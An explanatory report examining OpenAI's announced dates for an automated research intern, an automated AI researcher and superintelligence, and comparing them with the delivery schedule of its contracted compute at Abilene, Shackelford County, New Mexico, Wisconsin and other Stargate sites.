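# OpenAI's dated AI research milestones and the delivery schedule of its compute

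## How does a signed contract become compute that researchers can use?

OpenAI has set dates for three research goals: an automated AI research intern by September 2026, an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and, much more loosely, superintelligence within "a few thousand days" of a 2024 essay by its chief executive, Sam Altman. It has also arranged for many gigawatts of computing capacity, but most of it is due in later years, so some of it may start running too late to help build these systems.

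OpenAI uses "intern" to mean a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. The "researcher" would carry out larger projects, and "superintelligence" usually means AI that far outperforms the best human minds. Building any of them takes computing power, or "compute", which comes from data centres full of specialised chips called GPUs. Nvidia designs most of these chips.

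Companies state the size of a data centre by the electrical power it can draw. One gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts (MW). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks data centres through satellite images, permits and company statements, estimates that a 1 GW site draws enough electricity for around a million American homes. A headline figure of 10 GW is ambiguous, because it can refer to halls of working chips, a building site or a non-binding letter.

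### From a letter to a working model

A large deal often starts as a letter of intent, in which two companies set out what they hope to agree. In September 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced one with Nvidia for "at least 10 gigawatts" of systems, with Nvidia intending to invest up to $100 billion as the systems were deployed. The companies looked forward to settling the details within weeks. The 10 GW was still only announced capacity ten weeks later, when Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told an investor conference that the companies had no definitive agreement (Fortune, 2025).

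A binding contract turns announced capacity into contracted capacity, which the supplier has to deliver and the customer has to pay for, though the machines may not exist yet. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing, ended 2025 with about 3.1 GW of contracted power and a little over 850 MW of active power. It had added roughly 260 MW in the final quarter, and at that pace activating the rest would take more than two years. According to CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*, its customer contracts generally start either on a fixed date or when it delivers the capacity, so the signing date is a poor guide to when anyone can use the chips. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, has linked its recent revenue to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months in advance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

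Preliminary agreements can also lapse. TensorWave, another cloud company, had a provisional lease on up to 650 MW at a Texas campus, but it lapsed when the two sides missed the closing deadline. Soon afterwards TensorWave signed a six-year contract to supply OpenAI with 457 MW, according to ServerNews' *OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct*, a Russian-language report. TensorWave has yet to install the AMD Instinct chips for this contract. OpenAI should get access to the first of them in the first half of 2027 and to all of them by early 2028.

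Then someone has to find land and electricity. In August 2026, Nvidia and the developer SB Energy arranged to secure land, power and building shells for an initial 4.25 GW at a campus in Ohio, with OpenAI as the tenant (Mitchell, 2026, *NVIDIA backs Ohio AI campus for OpenAI at PORTS-Pike*). A company can fairly call such capacity "secured", even though the site's data centres are due to open between 2028 and 2030. Problems can arise before then. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that permits, lawsuits and supply-chain disruption can delay power connections, and that chips and equipment may run short (UA.News, *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, citing Fortune).

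Construction comes next, and outsiders can observe it. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives dates for an eight-building campus in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. (Stargate is OpenAI's name for its data-centre programme.) Land clearing began at the end of May 2024, the first racks of chips arrived in June 2025, and Building 1 was fully operational around 26 September 2025, sixteen months after clearing began. The outside of a building is a poor guide to what is happening inside. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete from above in March 2026, but Epoch AI estimates that they started running only in late May. It bases this estimate partly on the fact that Oracle still described only 200 MW of the campus as operational in late April.

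Oracle's *Abilene, Texas Data Center* gives a shorter timeline, with the first AI workloads running less than a year after construction began. Oracle is probably counting to the first job on a few racks and Epoch AI to a whole building in service, and they may also be counting from different starting dates. The whole building is the more useful measure for dating a training run.

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes a standard Nvidia rack as a cabinet a little over two metres tall that holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts. Building 1 needed hundreds of these racks, and installation alone took about three months, from the first racks to full operation. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a similar gap of one quarter between a chip's sale and its deployment at any site. Suppliers often announce this stage in chips instead of watts. In September 2026, Oracle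 reported that it had delivered more than 300,000 GPUs since the end of the previous quarter, a total for all its AI cloud customers, not only OpenAI.

At acceptance, the customer takes over the machines. Oracle told investors on its September 2026 earnings call that it had delivered six of the eight Abilene buildings, totaling 618 MW, to the customer, according to remarks quoted in Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. Epoch AI takes "delivered" to mean that the chips are installed and ready for use, since Oracle's role in the project is to supply them. That reading seems right. Capacity counts as running, or online, once it has power and installed chips and is doing OpenAI's work. Acceptance is the earliest announced step at which capacity comes close to meeting all three conditions.

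Once the machines are running, engineers have to join tens of thousands of chips into one cluster that is steady enough for a job lasting weeks or months. They then train the model by adjusting its internal numbers, using vast amounts of text and practice problems, and test what it can do and whether it is safe to release. The last step is releasing it to customers, although a research tool can count as finished sooner, when OpenAI's own staff start to use it. OpenAI has completed these steps with GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026 and, according to Oracle, trained at Abilene.

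### What a gigawatt holds

Some gigawatt figures count power for the whole site, and others count only power for the computers. IT capacity is the part of a site's power that reaches the computers, leaving out cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI finds that total site power runs 20 to 50% above IT capacity. Each Abilene building has an IT capacity of 103 MW and a total draw of about 147 MW, so the full campus of eight can be reported as either 824 MW or about 1.2 GW. A total that adds one supplier's IT capacity to another's total site power can be off by 40%.

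Even IT capacity includes a lot besides the GPUs. For a site with Nvidia's GB200 systems, Epoch AI multiplies the power of the GPUs by 1.53 to get the power of the servers that hold them, by 1.14 for switches and other equipment between servers, and by 1.4 for cooling and losses. The product is 2.44, so the GPUs get about 41% of the site's power. These are peak figures. Average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of capacity, because machines stand idle or need repair.

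Two sites with the same power can have different computing capacity because their chips differ. Capacity is therefore usually compared in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (an older chip) that would match a site's performance. Epoch AI calculates this by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's maximum rate of 8-bit arithmetic, then dividing by the H100's rate of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

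Building 1 at Abilene, which uses Nvidia's Blackwell generation, holds about 50,000 GPUs, equivalent to 127,000 H100s, on 147 MW of total power. For the next generation, Vera Rubin, a 1 GW installation holds up to 3,557 racks, according to the chairman of the manufacturer Foxconn, quoted in Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. At 72 GPUs a rack, that makes about 256,000 GPUs. Epoch AI projects 4.2 million H100-equivalents on 2 GW at a newer campus in Shackelford County, Texas, though none of it was running when Epoch AI made the estimate. The campus will likely use Vera Rubin, because Oracle has discussed it alongside its first deliveries of those racks, according to UA.News' *Oracle says contract with OpenAI is fully funded*. Dividing computing power by electrical power gives about 860,000 H100-equivalents per GW for Abilene's Building 1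 and a projected 2.1 million per GW for Shackelford County.

| Per gigawatt of total site power | Blackwell (Abilene, running) | Vera Rubin (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | about 340,000 | up to 256,000 |
| Site power per GPU | 2.9 kilowatts | 3.9 kilowatts |
| H100-equivalents | about 0.86 million | about 2.1 million |
| H100-equivalents per GPU | 2.5 | 8.2 |

Each Vera Rubin chip uses about a third more power than a Blackwell chip but does more than three times as much arithmetic. A gigawatt therefore powers fewer Vera Rubin chips, but together they do about 2.4 times as much arithmetic as a gigawatt of Blackwell chips.

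The right-hand column is uncertain because it combines a manufacturer's rack count with a research institute's projection and assumes that Foxconn's gigawatt means total site power. A separate estimate gives it some support. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects 5.1 million H100-equivalents on 1,750 MW of IT capacity by the end of 2028, which is also about 2.4 times Abilene's ratio. The chip count is less certain. Mitchell's article on the Ohio campus mentions 1.5 million GPUs per generation of hardware, which is 353,000 per gigawatt if it refers to the initial 4.25 GW and 188,000 if it refers to the full 8 GW. H100-equivalents also don't measure performance in practice, because they are based on data-sheet maximums and ignore memory and networking. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, cautioned that it had not independently verified the early Vera Rubin results it received from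 CoreWeave.

If the factor is roughly right, a gigawatt that starts in 2028 supplies more than twice as much computing power as one that started in 2025. OpenAI's delivery schedule would therefore be weighted even more toward later years in computing power than in gigawatts.

### Experiments, training runs and inference

Researchers use compute for experiments, which are mostly small or medium-sized runs that test an idea before anyone commits a large cluster to it. A final training run then uses the best of those ideas to produce the model, and it needs many chips working together for a long time. Epoch AI estimates that the cluster behind Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, had about 100,000 H100-equivalents, so a run of that size would fit inside one Abilene building. Location matters more for a final run than for experiments, because spreading one run across several sites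 adds points of failure. Epoch AI expected companies to keep training mostly in single data centres for a couple of years. Half a gigawatt is therefore less useful for a final run when it is split across several sites than when it is on one campus.

Inference means running a model after training, whether for paying customers or for OpenAI's own researchers. It matters more than usual for these goals because an automated researcher's usefulness is proportional to how many copies a company can run at once. Capacity that arrives too late to train the automated researcher may still determine how much research it does.

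Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware calculates from its filing that at most 27% went on serving customers and at least 66% on training, research and the company's internal use of its own models. Anthropic treats its machines as one shared pool and does not say how it divides them. OpenAI filed confidentially for its own stock-market listing, so no comparable public filing shows how much of its running capacity is research compute, and applying Anthropic's ratio to OpenAI would be a guess.

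### The lead-time test

The lead time is the time between capacity starting to run and the release, or internal use, of a model that OpenAI trained on it. It has three parts: setting up the cluster (*S*), training (*T*) and testing (*E*). For a milestone due on date *D*, the latest useful starting date is

cutoff = *D* − (*S* + *T* + *E*).

Capacity that is running by the cutoff comes before the milestone and can help train the system. Capacity that starts after the cutoff but no later than *D* coincides with the milestone and is mainly useful for running the finished system. Capacity that starts after *D* follows the milestone.

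Suppose a company promises a new system for 1 December 2030. It allows one month for setting up, four for training and two for testing. That lead time of seven months makes 1 May the cutoff for new capacity to help train the system. The company has contracts for 1.8 GW, of which 300 MW starts running in February 2030, 500 MW in August and the last gigawatt in March 2031. At most 300 MW, or one-sixth of the total, could have helped to train the system, although the press will probably link it to a 1.8 GW programme. The August capacity starts after the cutoff but before the launch, and the final gigawatt starts after the launch.

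Each instalment needs its own date, since sites open building by building and one contract can fall on both sides of the cutoff. Even though the August machines arrive after the cutoff, they could take over customer traffic and free older chips for training, or run some of the late experiments. If the company cut its lead time to three months, the cutoff would move to 1 September and the August machines would arrive early enough. The gigawatt due in March 2031 would be too late under any plausible lead time.

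Meeting the cutoff shows only that capacity could have helped. The company might have used all 300 MW to serve its customers from the first day, and neither a satellite image nor a supplier's earnings call would show that.

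## What did OpenAI say it would build, and by when?

The lead-time test requires a due date for each system and a description clear enough to recognise it by. OpenAI set the dates for the intern and the researcher in October 2025 and has not moved them, but it has changed its descriptions of both systems considerably. Superintelligence has neither a firm date nor a settled description.

### The October 2025 livestream

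OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave both dates in a livestream on 28 October 2025, in which he and Altman presented the company's plans and took questions from the public. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*, he said OpenAI planned to have a system with the abilities of a research intern, which would significantly speed up human research, by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. He said these were internal dates and that "we may be completely wrong about them", as transcribed in *Quotes on OpenAI's timelines to automated research*, a LessWrong post.

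Pachocki called the researcher a "system capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects". In *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, Harvey (2025) took this to mean an AI that handles entire projects as well as answering questions. The phrase doesn't specify a size, so a "larger" project could take a month or three years.

Altman brought up the researcher when asked when AGI (artificial general intelligence, loosely AI that can match people at most intellectual work) would arrive. He called the term "hugely overloaded". He said OpenAI aimed to have "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 and would "define what that means" rather than seek a definition of AGI that satisfied everyone, as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. The researcher goal therefore partly stands in for an AGI date, and Altman set it before OpenAI had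 finished defining it. He also said that OpenAI had no complete internal system significantly more advanced than its public ones, so both goals were forecasts about systems that did not exist yet.

Altman summarised the livestream in a post on X the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had "internal goals" of having an AI research intern by September 2026, "running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs", and a true automated researcher by March 2028. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, he added that "we may totally fail at this goal", but that the public deserved to know about it because the possible effects were so large. He expected OpenAI's systems to make small discoveries in 2026 and possibly big ones in 2028.

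Altman wrote only of *having* the intern, as an internal goal, so for the lead-time test, the lead time ends when OpenAI's own staff start to use it. Some readers took the intern for a forthcoming product, and TechRadar discussed it as something OpenAI might offer to the public.

### Thirty gigawatts, at the same event

On the same livestream, Altman said OpenAI had committed to about 30 GW of compute at a cost of about $1.4 trillion. The Decoder lists the partners as AMD, Broadcom, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and SoftBank. The cost works out to about $47 billion per gigawatt, consistent with the capital cost of more than $40 billion per gigawatt given in techpartner.news' *Altman touts trillion-dollar AI vision as OpenAI restructures to chase scale*.

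Altman described the 30 GW as "committed", a looser term than "contracted", and Fortune (2025) repeated the word a week later. The total almost certainly mixed binding contracts with announced capacity, because Nvidia is on the list of partners and its 10 GW was still under a letter of intent at the time. Most of the 30 GW had yet to be built, and Altman's post gave no delivery schedule. Altman did not say that the 30 GW was there to produce the researcher by March 2028, though people who heard the two announcements together could easily have assumed so.

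He also described a much bigger idea, an "infrastructure factory" that could create a gigawatt of compute every week. At that pace, OpenAI could add another 30 GW in about seven months. He hoped to bring the cost down to around $20 billion per gigawatt over the equipment's five-year life. But "we're not committed to this yet," he said, according to Briefly's *5 interesting quotes from Sam Altman's livestream*. In his post, he said the plan depended on more confidence in future models and revenue, among other things. The factory is therefore an aspiration and doesn't belong in any count of announced or contracted capacity.

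### How the descriptions changed

In March 2026, Pachocki told MIT Technology Review that the intern would be a system to which people could delegate tasks "that would take a person a few days" (Heaven, 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*). Heaven describes the intern as able to take on a small number of specific research problems "by itself".

The AI researcher described in that interview is the most ambitious version on record. It would consist of many AI agents working together on problems too large or complex for people. Heaven's examples extend well beyond AI research to mathematics, physics, biology, chemistry, business and policy. Pachocki imagined "a whole research lab in a data center", but said "you still want people in charge and setting the goals". He was more cautious about the tools he had at the time. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's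 chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, AI could do in a weekend experiments that used to take him a week of coding, but he would not yet let it design a complex system on its own.

The wording became much softer in June. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) kept the March 2028 date but wrote that OpenAI "may have a significant fraction" of its research done by then by AI systems "in tandem with" its own researchers. They still listed an automated AI researcher as one of the company's three main goals. But the milestone now depended on how much of the research AI does, not on whether a certain kind of system exists, and "a significant fraction" could mean 20% or 80%. OpenAI could reach 20% with a system that never completes a large project alone.

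On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* again described the researcher as a system, one that "can work under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend. This is a narrower field than the one in the March interview. For the intern, OpenAI kept the task length of a few days and specified "well-defined research tasks under human direction". It said it had reached the intern goal, by its own measurements, and was making "strong progress" toward the researcher.

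| Version | Task length | Autonomy | Human role | Can outsiders test it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intern, October 2025 | Not stated | Abilities of a research intern | Uses it to speed up research | No, too vague |
| Intern, March 2026 | A few days | Takes on specific problems by itself | Delegates tasks | Partly, given access |
| Intern, September 2026 | Up to at least a few days | Does well-defined tasks | Directs the work | Partly, but there is no pass mark |
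| Researcher, October 2025 | "Larger" projects | Completes them autonomously | Not stated | No, project size is undefined |
| Researcher, March 2026 | Projects too large or complex for people | Many agents run as a research lab | In charge, sets goals | Partly, through published results |
| Researcher, June 2026 | Not stated | Does "a significant fraction" of research | Works in tandem with AI | No, the share is undefined and internal |
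| Researcher, September 2026 | Not stated | Advances research under supervision | Supervises | No, there is no task or threshold |

"Autonomously delivering" in October and "people in charge" in March are compatible, because a person can choose a project that a system then completes autonomously. The June wording is harder to reconcile with the original goal, because it doesn't require AI to deliver a whole project. The September version is closer to the original, but "supervision" could mean anything from approving every experiment to reading a monthly report.

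Outside accounts also leave it unclear how independent the 2028 system would be. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input, which goes further than OpenAI did. OpenAI wrote in the same post that people "still set our research priorities", but it was describing its work in 2026 and did not promise that this would still be true in 2028. Pachocki's March remark about people setting the goals casts doubt on readings that the system would be fully independent. It might choose its own experiments, or even its own smaller questions, within a programme that people have set.

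The reason for keeping people involved has changed too. On the livestream, OpenAI presented a fully autonomous researcher as simply the more advanced system. By June, Altman and Pachocki were writing that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want" and that it would be dangerous. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published the same day as OpenAI's September post, Pachocki (2026) argued that the main difficulty in automating AI research is keeping people part of the process. If OpenAI holds to this, it might choose to have people supervise the system it presents in March 2028 even if the system could work without them.

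The date is now also conditional. In October 2025 Altman and Pachocki warned that they might fail or be wrong. In September 2026 OpenAI added that it would slow or stop development if it found an unacceptable safety risk, and it had already paused some training for two weeks that summer. Pachocki wrote that he expected and hoped for voluntary slowdowns across the industry. OpenAI could therefore miss March 2028 even with plenty of compute, so a late AI researcher would not by itself show that the data centres were late.

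### What a test would need

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the intern goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the assessment. The criticism is fair, but the September definition is the most testable of the three descriptions of the intern, because someone with access to the system could give it research tasks that take skilled people a few days and count how many it finishes.

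That person would still have to decide what counts as a pass, because OpenAI has not said how often the intern must succeed or how much help it may receive. Suppose one system completes nine out of ten such tasks after a single instruction, and another completes two out of ten with a researcher correcting it every hour. Both can "carry out" tasks "under human direction", but only the first would save a researcher much time. The choice of tasks also matters, because someone has to do the work of defining a task before it counts as "well-defined".

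The researcher is harder to test, and OpenAI has less than a year and a half from its September 2026 post to say what would count. A public test could name research projects in advance, say how long they would take a human team, and limit the help that people may give. Outsiders could check results under the March 2026 version without access to the system, because mathematicians can examine a proof and other laboratories can repeat an experiment, but they would still need to know how much of the work people had done. They have no comparable way to check the June version, since only OpenAI knows how it divides its research between staff and machines.

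### "A few thousand days"

The superintelligence statement is a year older than the other two and much less specific. In *The Intelligence Age*, an essay dated 23 September 2024, Altman (2024) wrote, "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days (!)." He conceded that it may take longer, as The Decoder's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman predicts "Intelligence Age"* notes. News reports tended to shorten this. The headline of Morris (2024), *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, keeps the "could be" but omits that it may take longer.

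Altman published the essay on his personal blog, and the sentence describes what might happen. He did not call it an OpenAI goal or commit to building anything by a certain date. "A few thousand" has no clear upper limit, and he added that "it may take longer," so the statement would not become false on any particular date. By contrast, anyone can check in March 2028 whether OpenAI has built its AI researcher, though they may disagree about whether the system qualifies.

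On the October 2025 livestream, Pachocki said it was possible that deep learning systems were "less than a decade away from superintelligence", which he defined as systems smarter than humans across a large number of critical actions, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. That gives an outer date of October 2035, but because he said only that this was possible, reaching 2036 without superintelligence would not refute him. He also did not say which actions are critical.

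September 2026 and March 2028 can each serve as *D* in the formula for the cutoff. "A few thousand days" can serve only as a wide range of dates, so the cutoff would depend mostly on which date one chose.

### Which targets come with an amount of compute?

Only the intern has a stated GPU count, the "hundreds of thousands of GPUs" in Altman's post. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East applies that figure to the researcher as well, but in Altman's sentence it follows the intern and comes before any mention of the researcher. It would also be odd for OpenAI to plan on the same number of chips for a far more capable system eighteen months later.

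At Abilene's ratio of about 340,000 Blackwell GPUs per gigawatt of total site power, 200,000 GPUs would need about 0.6 GW and 900,000 about 2.6 GW, or 2% to 9% of the 30 GW given in the same livestream. Other chips would change the range, but the intern clearly required far less than the whole programme.

The purpose of the GPUs is less clear. "Running on" most naturally refers to inference, with many copies of the finished intern working at once. That would fit Pachocki's emphasis, on the livestream, on the computing power a model uses while it reasons. But Altman may have been speaking loosely about all the machines OpenAI would use for research, including training. If he meant only inference, capacity that started just before September 2026 could count fully toward the goal, but if he included training, some of the capacity would have had to start months earlier.

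OpenAI has linked progress on its automated AI researcher to compute without saying how much it would need. In his September essay, Pachocki describes automated AI research as "a more dramatic form of scaling intelligence with compute". In a post the same day, OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks ease. Altman made a similar point about superintelligence in his 2024 essay. He wrote that AI would need a lot of energy and chips and that computing had to become cheaper, according to heise online's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"*, but there is no figure for how much compute superintelligence would take.

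OpenAI's executives mostly give reasons other than the research milestones for the size of the building programme. Altman justified the 30 GW by the growth he expected in model capability and revenue. In an earlier message to staff about a far larger target of 250 GW, reported by The Information, he wrote that OpenAI was "in a compute competition against better-resourced companies". In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), finance chief Sarah Friar listed user growth, business commitments, revenue and progress in model capability among the evidence behind the company's investments, and described the aim as deploying capacity "against credible demand". She also mentioned "technical and commercial milestones" that help decide when projects advance, but did not name the intern or the researcher.

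The compute may still matter to the researcher, but OpenAI has never said how much of the 30 GW the researcher needs, so there is no published requirement to compare the deliveries with.

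## When do the Oracle sites come online?

Outsiders can work out when the machines start even without a published requirement. Oracle's sites are a good place to begin because their addresses are known, so outsiders can check the companies' dates against building filings, power agreements and satellite images.

### The contract

*OpenAI plans to build 5 giant U.S. 'Stargate' datacenters* (Goldman, 2025) reports that OpenAI and Oracle agreed in July 2025 to develop up to 4.5 GW of capacity, in a deal worth more than $300 billion over five years. This capacity was in addition to the campus already under construction in Abilene, Texas. By the end of October the companies had named four more sites: Shackelford County, Texas; Doña Ana County, New Mexico; Port Washington, Wisconsin; and Saline Township, Michigan.

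The four sites have a combined planned IT capacity of 5,040 MW. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) puts their total site power at about 6.9 GW in its April overview. Neither figure matches the contract's 4.5 GW, so the contract may cover only part of some campuses, or the plans may have grown since July 2025. Oracle said in March 2026 that it had "completed" the leasing for the 4.5 GW, so that capacity was under contract, but none of it was running.

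OpenAI's payments to Oracle, more than $300 billion over five years, will average over $60 billion a year. Oracle (2026) reported that its cloud infrastructure business took in $7.4 billion from all its customers between June and August 2026, or about $30 billion a year. OpenAI therefore can't yet have been paying close to the average, and its payments will have to rise steeply as the later sites open.

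Oracle's leases give a rough idea of when the sites will come online. At the end of February 2026, Oracle had signed $261 billion of leases that had not yet begun, nearly all for data centres, according to Primary Ignition's *Oracle Cloud Revenue Growth Hits 30% as $664B Backlog Mounts* (2026). It expected them to begin between March 2026 and May 2028 (the last quarter of its 2026 fiscal year through its 2028 fiscal year). A lease usually begins when the landlord hands over the building, and the chips go in afterwards. If installing them takes six months, the last of these buildings would start running in late 2028. The leases cover Oracle's other customers too, but the dates fit what is happening at OpenAI's sites.

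### Abilene

Crusoe, the company developing the Abilene campus, started putting up the first two buildings in September 2024 and announced a year later that they were operational. The data-centre tracking firm Cleanview says in *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* that it has not measured a faster timeline anywhere. The announcement was probably a little early for Building 2. Epoch AI counts only Building 1 as running in September 2025, because satellite images from that month still show trucks and construction equipment around Building 2. It counts Building 2 as running from 24 December, the completion date in a state filing. By that count, OpenAI had 206 MW of running IT capacity at Abilene at the end of 2025.

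All eight buildings, about 1.2 GW of total site power, were due to be finished by mid-2026. In the first winter, power and cooling faults took the campus offline for days at a time. Buildings 3 and 4 were due in March 2026, according to their building permits. Epoch AI estimates that they started running on 23 May, but Cleanview cites a Crusoe press release as evidence that they were still not online in June.

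Oracle's delivery figures support the later date for at least one of Buildings 3 and 4. On its September earnings call, Oracle said it had delivered 131,000 GPUs to Abilene between June and August, 1.9 times as many as in the previous quarter (quoted by Constellation Research). That puts deliveries between March and May at about 69,000, and the total for the two quarters at about 200,000. Crusoe says each building holds 50,000 GPUs, so that total would fill four buildings. It looks as if Oracle filled Buildings 3 to 6 over those six months. If it did, Buildings 3 and 4 had only about 69,000 of their 100,000 GPUs at the end of May, and at least one of them can't have been fully running.

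Delivery then sped up. In late July the last four buildings had roofs, but Epoch AI could not confirm that any of them were in use. By 10 September Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW of IT capacity. Oracle gave no date for the other two.

Epoch AI estimates that Buildings 7 and 8 came online around 1 November 2026, which would bring the campus to its full 824 MW. This estimate may be slightly early. Epoch AI noticed that Building 8 in March looked much as Building 3 had in September 2025, and assumed it would also take seven months to finish. But Epoch AI now dates Building 3's opening to late May instead of April, which makes the gap eight months and would mean Building 8 came online in late November. As of early December, 618 MW at Abilene is confirmed and the last 206 MW has probably only just come online, about five months after the original target.

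Oracle delivered 850 MW of data-centre capacity in the June-to-August quarter, but that total covers all its customers, not only OpenAI. The 131,000 GPUs at Abilene account for about 270 MW of IT capacity, based on 50,000 GPUs and 103 MW per building. OpenAI uses the campus for both training and inference.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Oracle announced a 600 MW expansion of Abilene on a neighbouring site. On 6 March 2026, Bloomberg reported that they had dropped it. Oracle called the coverage "false and incorrect", but its reply covered the existing campus and the 4.5 GW agreement, not the expansion lease, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*. Sachin Katti, who works on scaling OpenAI's compute, wrote that OpenAI had considered a larger campus but decided to put the extra capacity in "other locations", according to TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI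 drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center*.

Press reports gave several reasons, including failed financing talks and bad feeling between OpenAI and Crusoe after the winter outage. The Information's explanation was that the expansion site would have no power for about a year, by which time Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips would be available. That is reason enough if the choice was between older chips at Abilene and newer ones elsewhere. The companies had never finalised the lease, so OpenAI lost no contracted capacity, and Microsoft later took over the neighbouring site. OpenAI did give up a possible earlier start. With power in spring 2027, the expansion might have been running well before March 2028, while most of the "other locations" are due at the end of 2028.

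### Shackelford County and the Texas permits

The developer Vantage Data Centers is building a campus called Frontier about 20 kilometres from the Abilene campus, with ten buildings of 140 MW of IT capacity each. Frontier is the only one of the four later sites with a separate projected date for every building.

Vantage and Oracle originally said the first building would come online in the second half of 2026. Epoch AI notes that Vantage's date, late 2026, is for handing the building over to the tenant, before the installation is complete. Cleanview's *Stargate Frontier* compares progress at the site with progress at Abilene and projects first power between late 2026 and the second quarter of 2027, with most of the buildings following during 2027. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* gives later dates, with Building 1 running in August 2027 and Building 10 in November 2028.

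Most of the difference comes from method. Epoch AI takes the construction completion dates that the developer filed with the state, starting with 15 February 2027 for Building 1, and adds six months for installing and testing equipment. Abilene needed less time. Epoch AI estimates that Building 2 there started running on its filed completion date and Building 4 about two months after its filed date. With a similar gap, the first Shackelford building would start running in spring 2027, within Cleanview's range.

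Even so, Epoch AI's dates seem safer to use. Abilene draws on the public grid as well as its own gas plant, but Frontier will have no grid connection, so its buildings can't run until its gas engines do. Cleanview saw no generating equipment there in satellite images from April 2026.

The gas plant also needed an air permit, and for a while it looked as if politics might delay it. VoltaGrid, which was building the plant, had a permit for 210 engines with 709 MW of capacity and had applied to replace it with one for 620 engines and 2,582 MW. Vantage went ahead with all ten buildings before VoltaGrid received the larger permit. The full plant has 258 MW of engines per building, including spare capacity, so the first permit would have covered two or three buildings.

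Texas Governor Greg Abbott stopped new data centres from connecting to the grid in August 2026 and ordered an audit of their effects. Frontier didn't need the grid, but on 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to stop approving permits for data-centre projects, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. Abbott lost his bid for re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised her own moratorium. CNA's *Texas resumes issuing data center air permits, regulator says* reported that two weeks later the regulator confirmed it was issuing permits again. The regulator said it had resumed because the grid operator had finished collecting information on how the projects would affect communities.

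VoltaGrid received the full permit on 19 November, Thomas (2026) reported the next day in *Texas Clears the Way*. The pause does not seem to have delayed the project, since the regulator had originally expected to issue this permit on 15 December. Hinojosa takes office on 19 January 2027, but she has said she has no power to stop data centres that already hold their permits.

VoltaGrid still has to install and run the engines. *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Texas had permitted about 24 GW of on-site gas plants for data centres by 18 November, but only about 3 GW of that was operating or under construction. Under Epoch AI's schedule, the larger permit starts to matter around November 2027, when the third building is due and the smaller permit would have been running out.

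Epoch AI expects five Shackelford buildings, with 700 MW of IT capacity, to be online by the end of March 2028. It dates Building 5 to 8 March and Building 6 to 4 April, so the count would change if the schedule moved a few weeks earlier or later. Epoch AI has lowered its estimate of the finished campus's computing power from 4.2 million H100-equivalents in April to 3.6 million in July. The lower estimate still gives Shackelford about twice as much computing power per megawatt of IT capacity as Abilene.

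### New Mexico, Wisconsin and Michigan

The Doña Ana County campus is the largest of the five, and its opening date is the hardest to estimate. It would have 1,750 MW of IT capacity, powered by up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells, which produce electricity from natural gas without burning it. Before the AI boom, customers generally used this manufacturer's fuel cells for installations of a few megawatts. OpenAI and its partners announced the campus in September 2025, but gave only a general three-year period for the whole group of new sites.

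Construction began in October 2025. In June 2026, satellite images showed structural work on the main buildings but no finished roofs. A stormwater permit lists 31 December 2027 as the end of construction. Epoch AI adds a year because of the state of the site and projects full capacity in the fourth quarter of 2028.

Problems with the gas supply could delay the campus further. In March 2026 New Mexico's Land Office blocked a pipeline meant to serve it, and environmental groups have asked federal regulators to slow the permitting. If the groups succeed, the delay could last years, according to Cleanview. In September Oracle was still applying for the site's air permit.

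Port Washington has the most stable completion date. W.Media's *OpenAI, Oracle and Vantage Data Centers announce Stargate data center site* (2025) reported close to a gigawatt in four buildings, with completion in 2028, and current projections still give that year. Vantage broke ground in January 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin* reports that two of the buildings were about half roofed by late July and projects 902 MW of IT capacity by the end of 2028. Baxtel, a data-centre directory, lists the first three buildings for the third quarter of 2028 and the last for the fourth.

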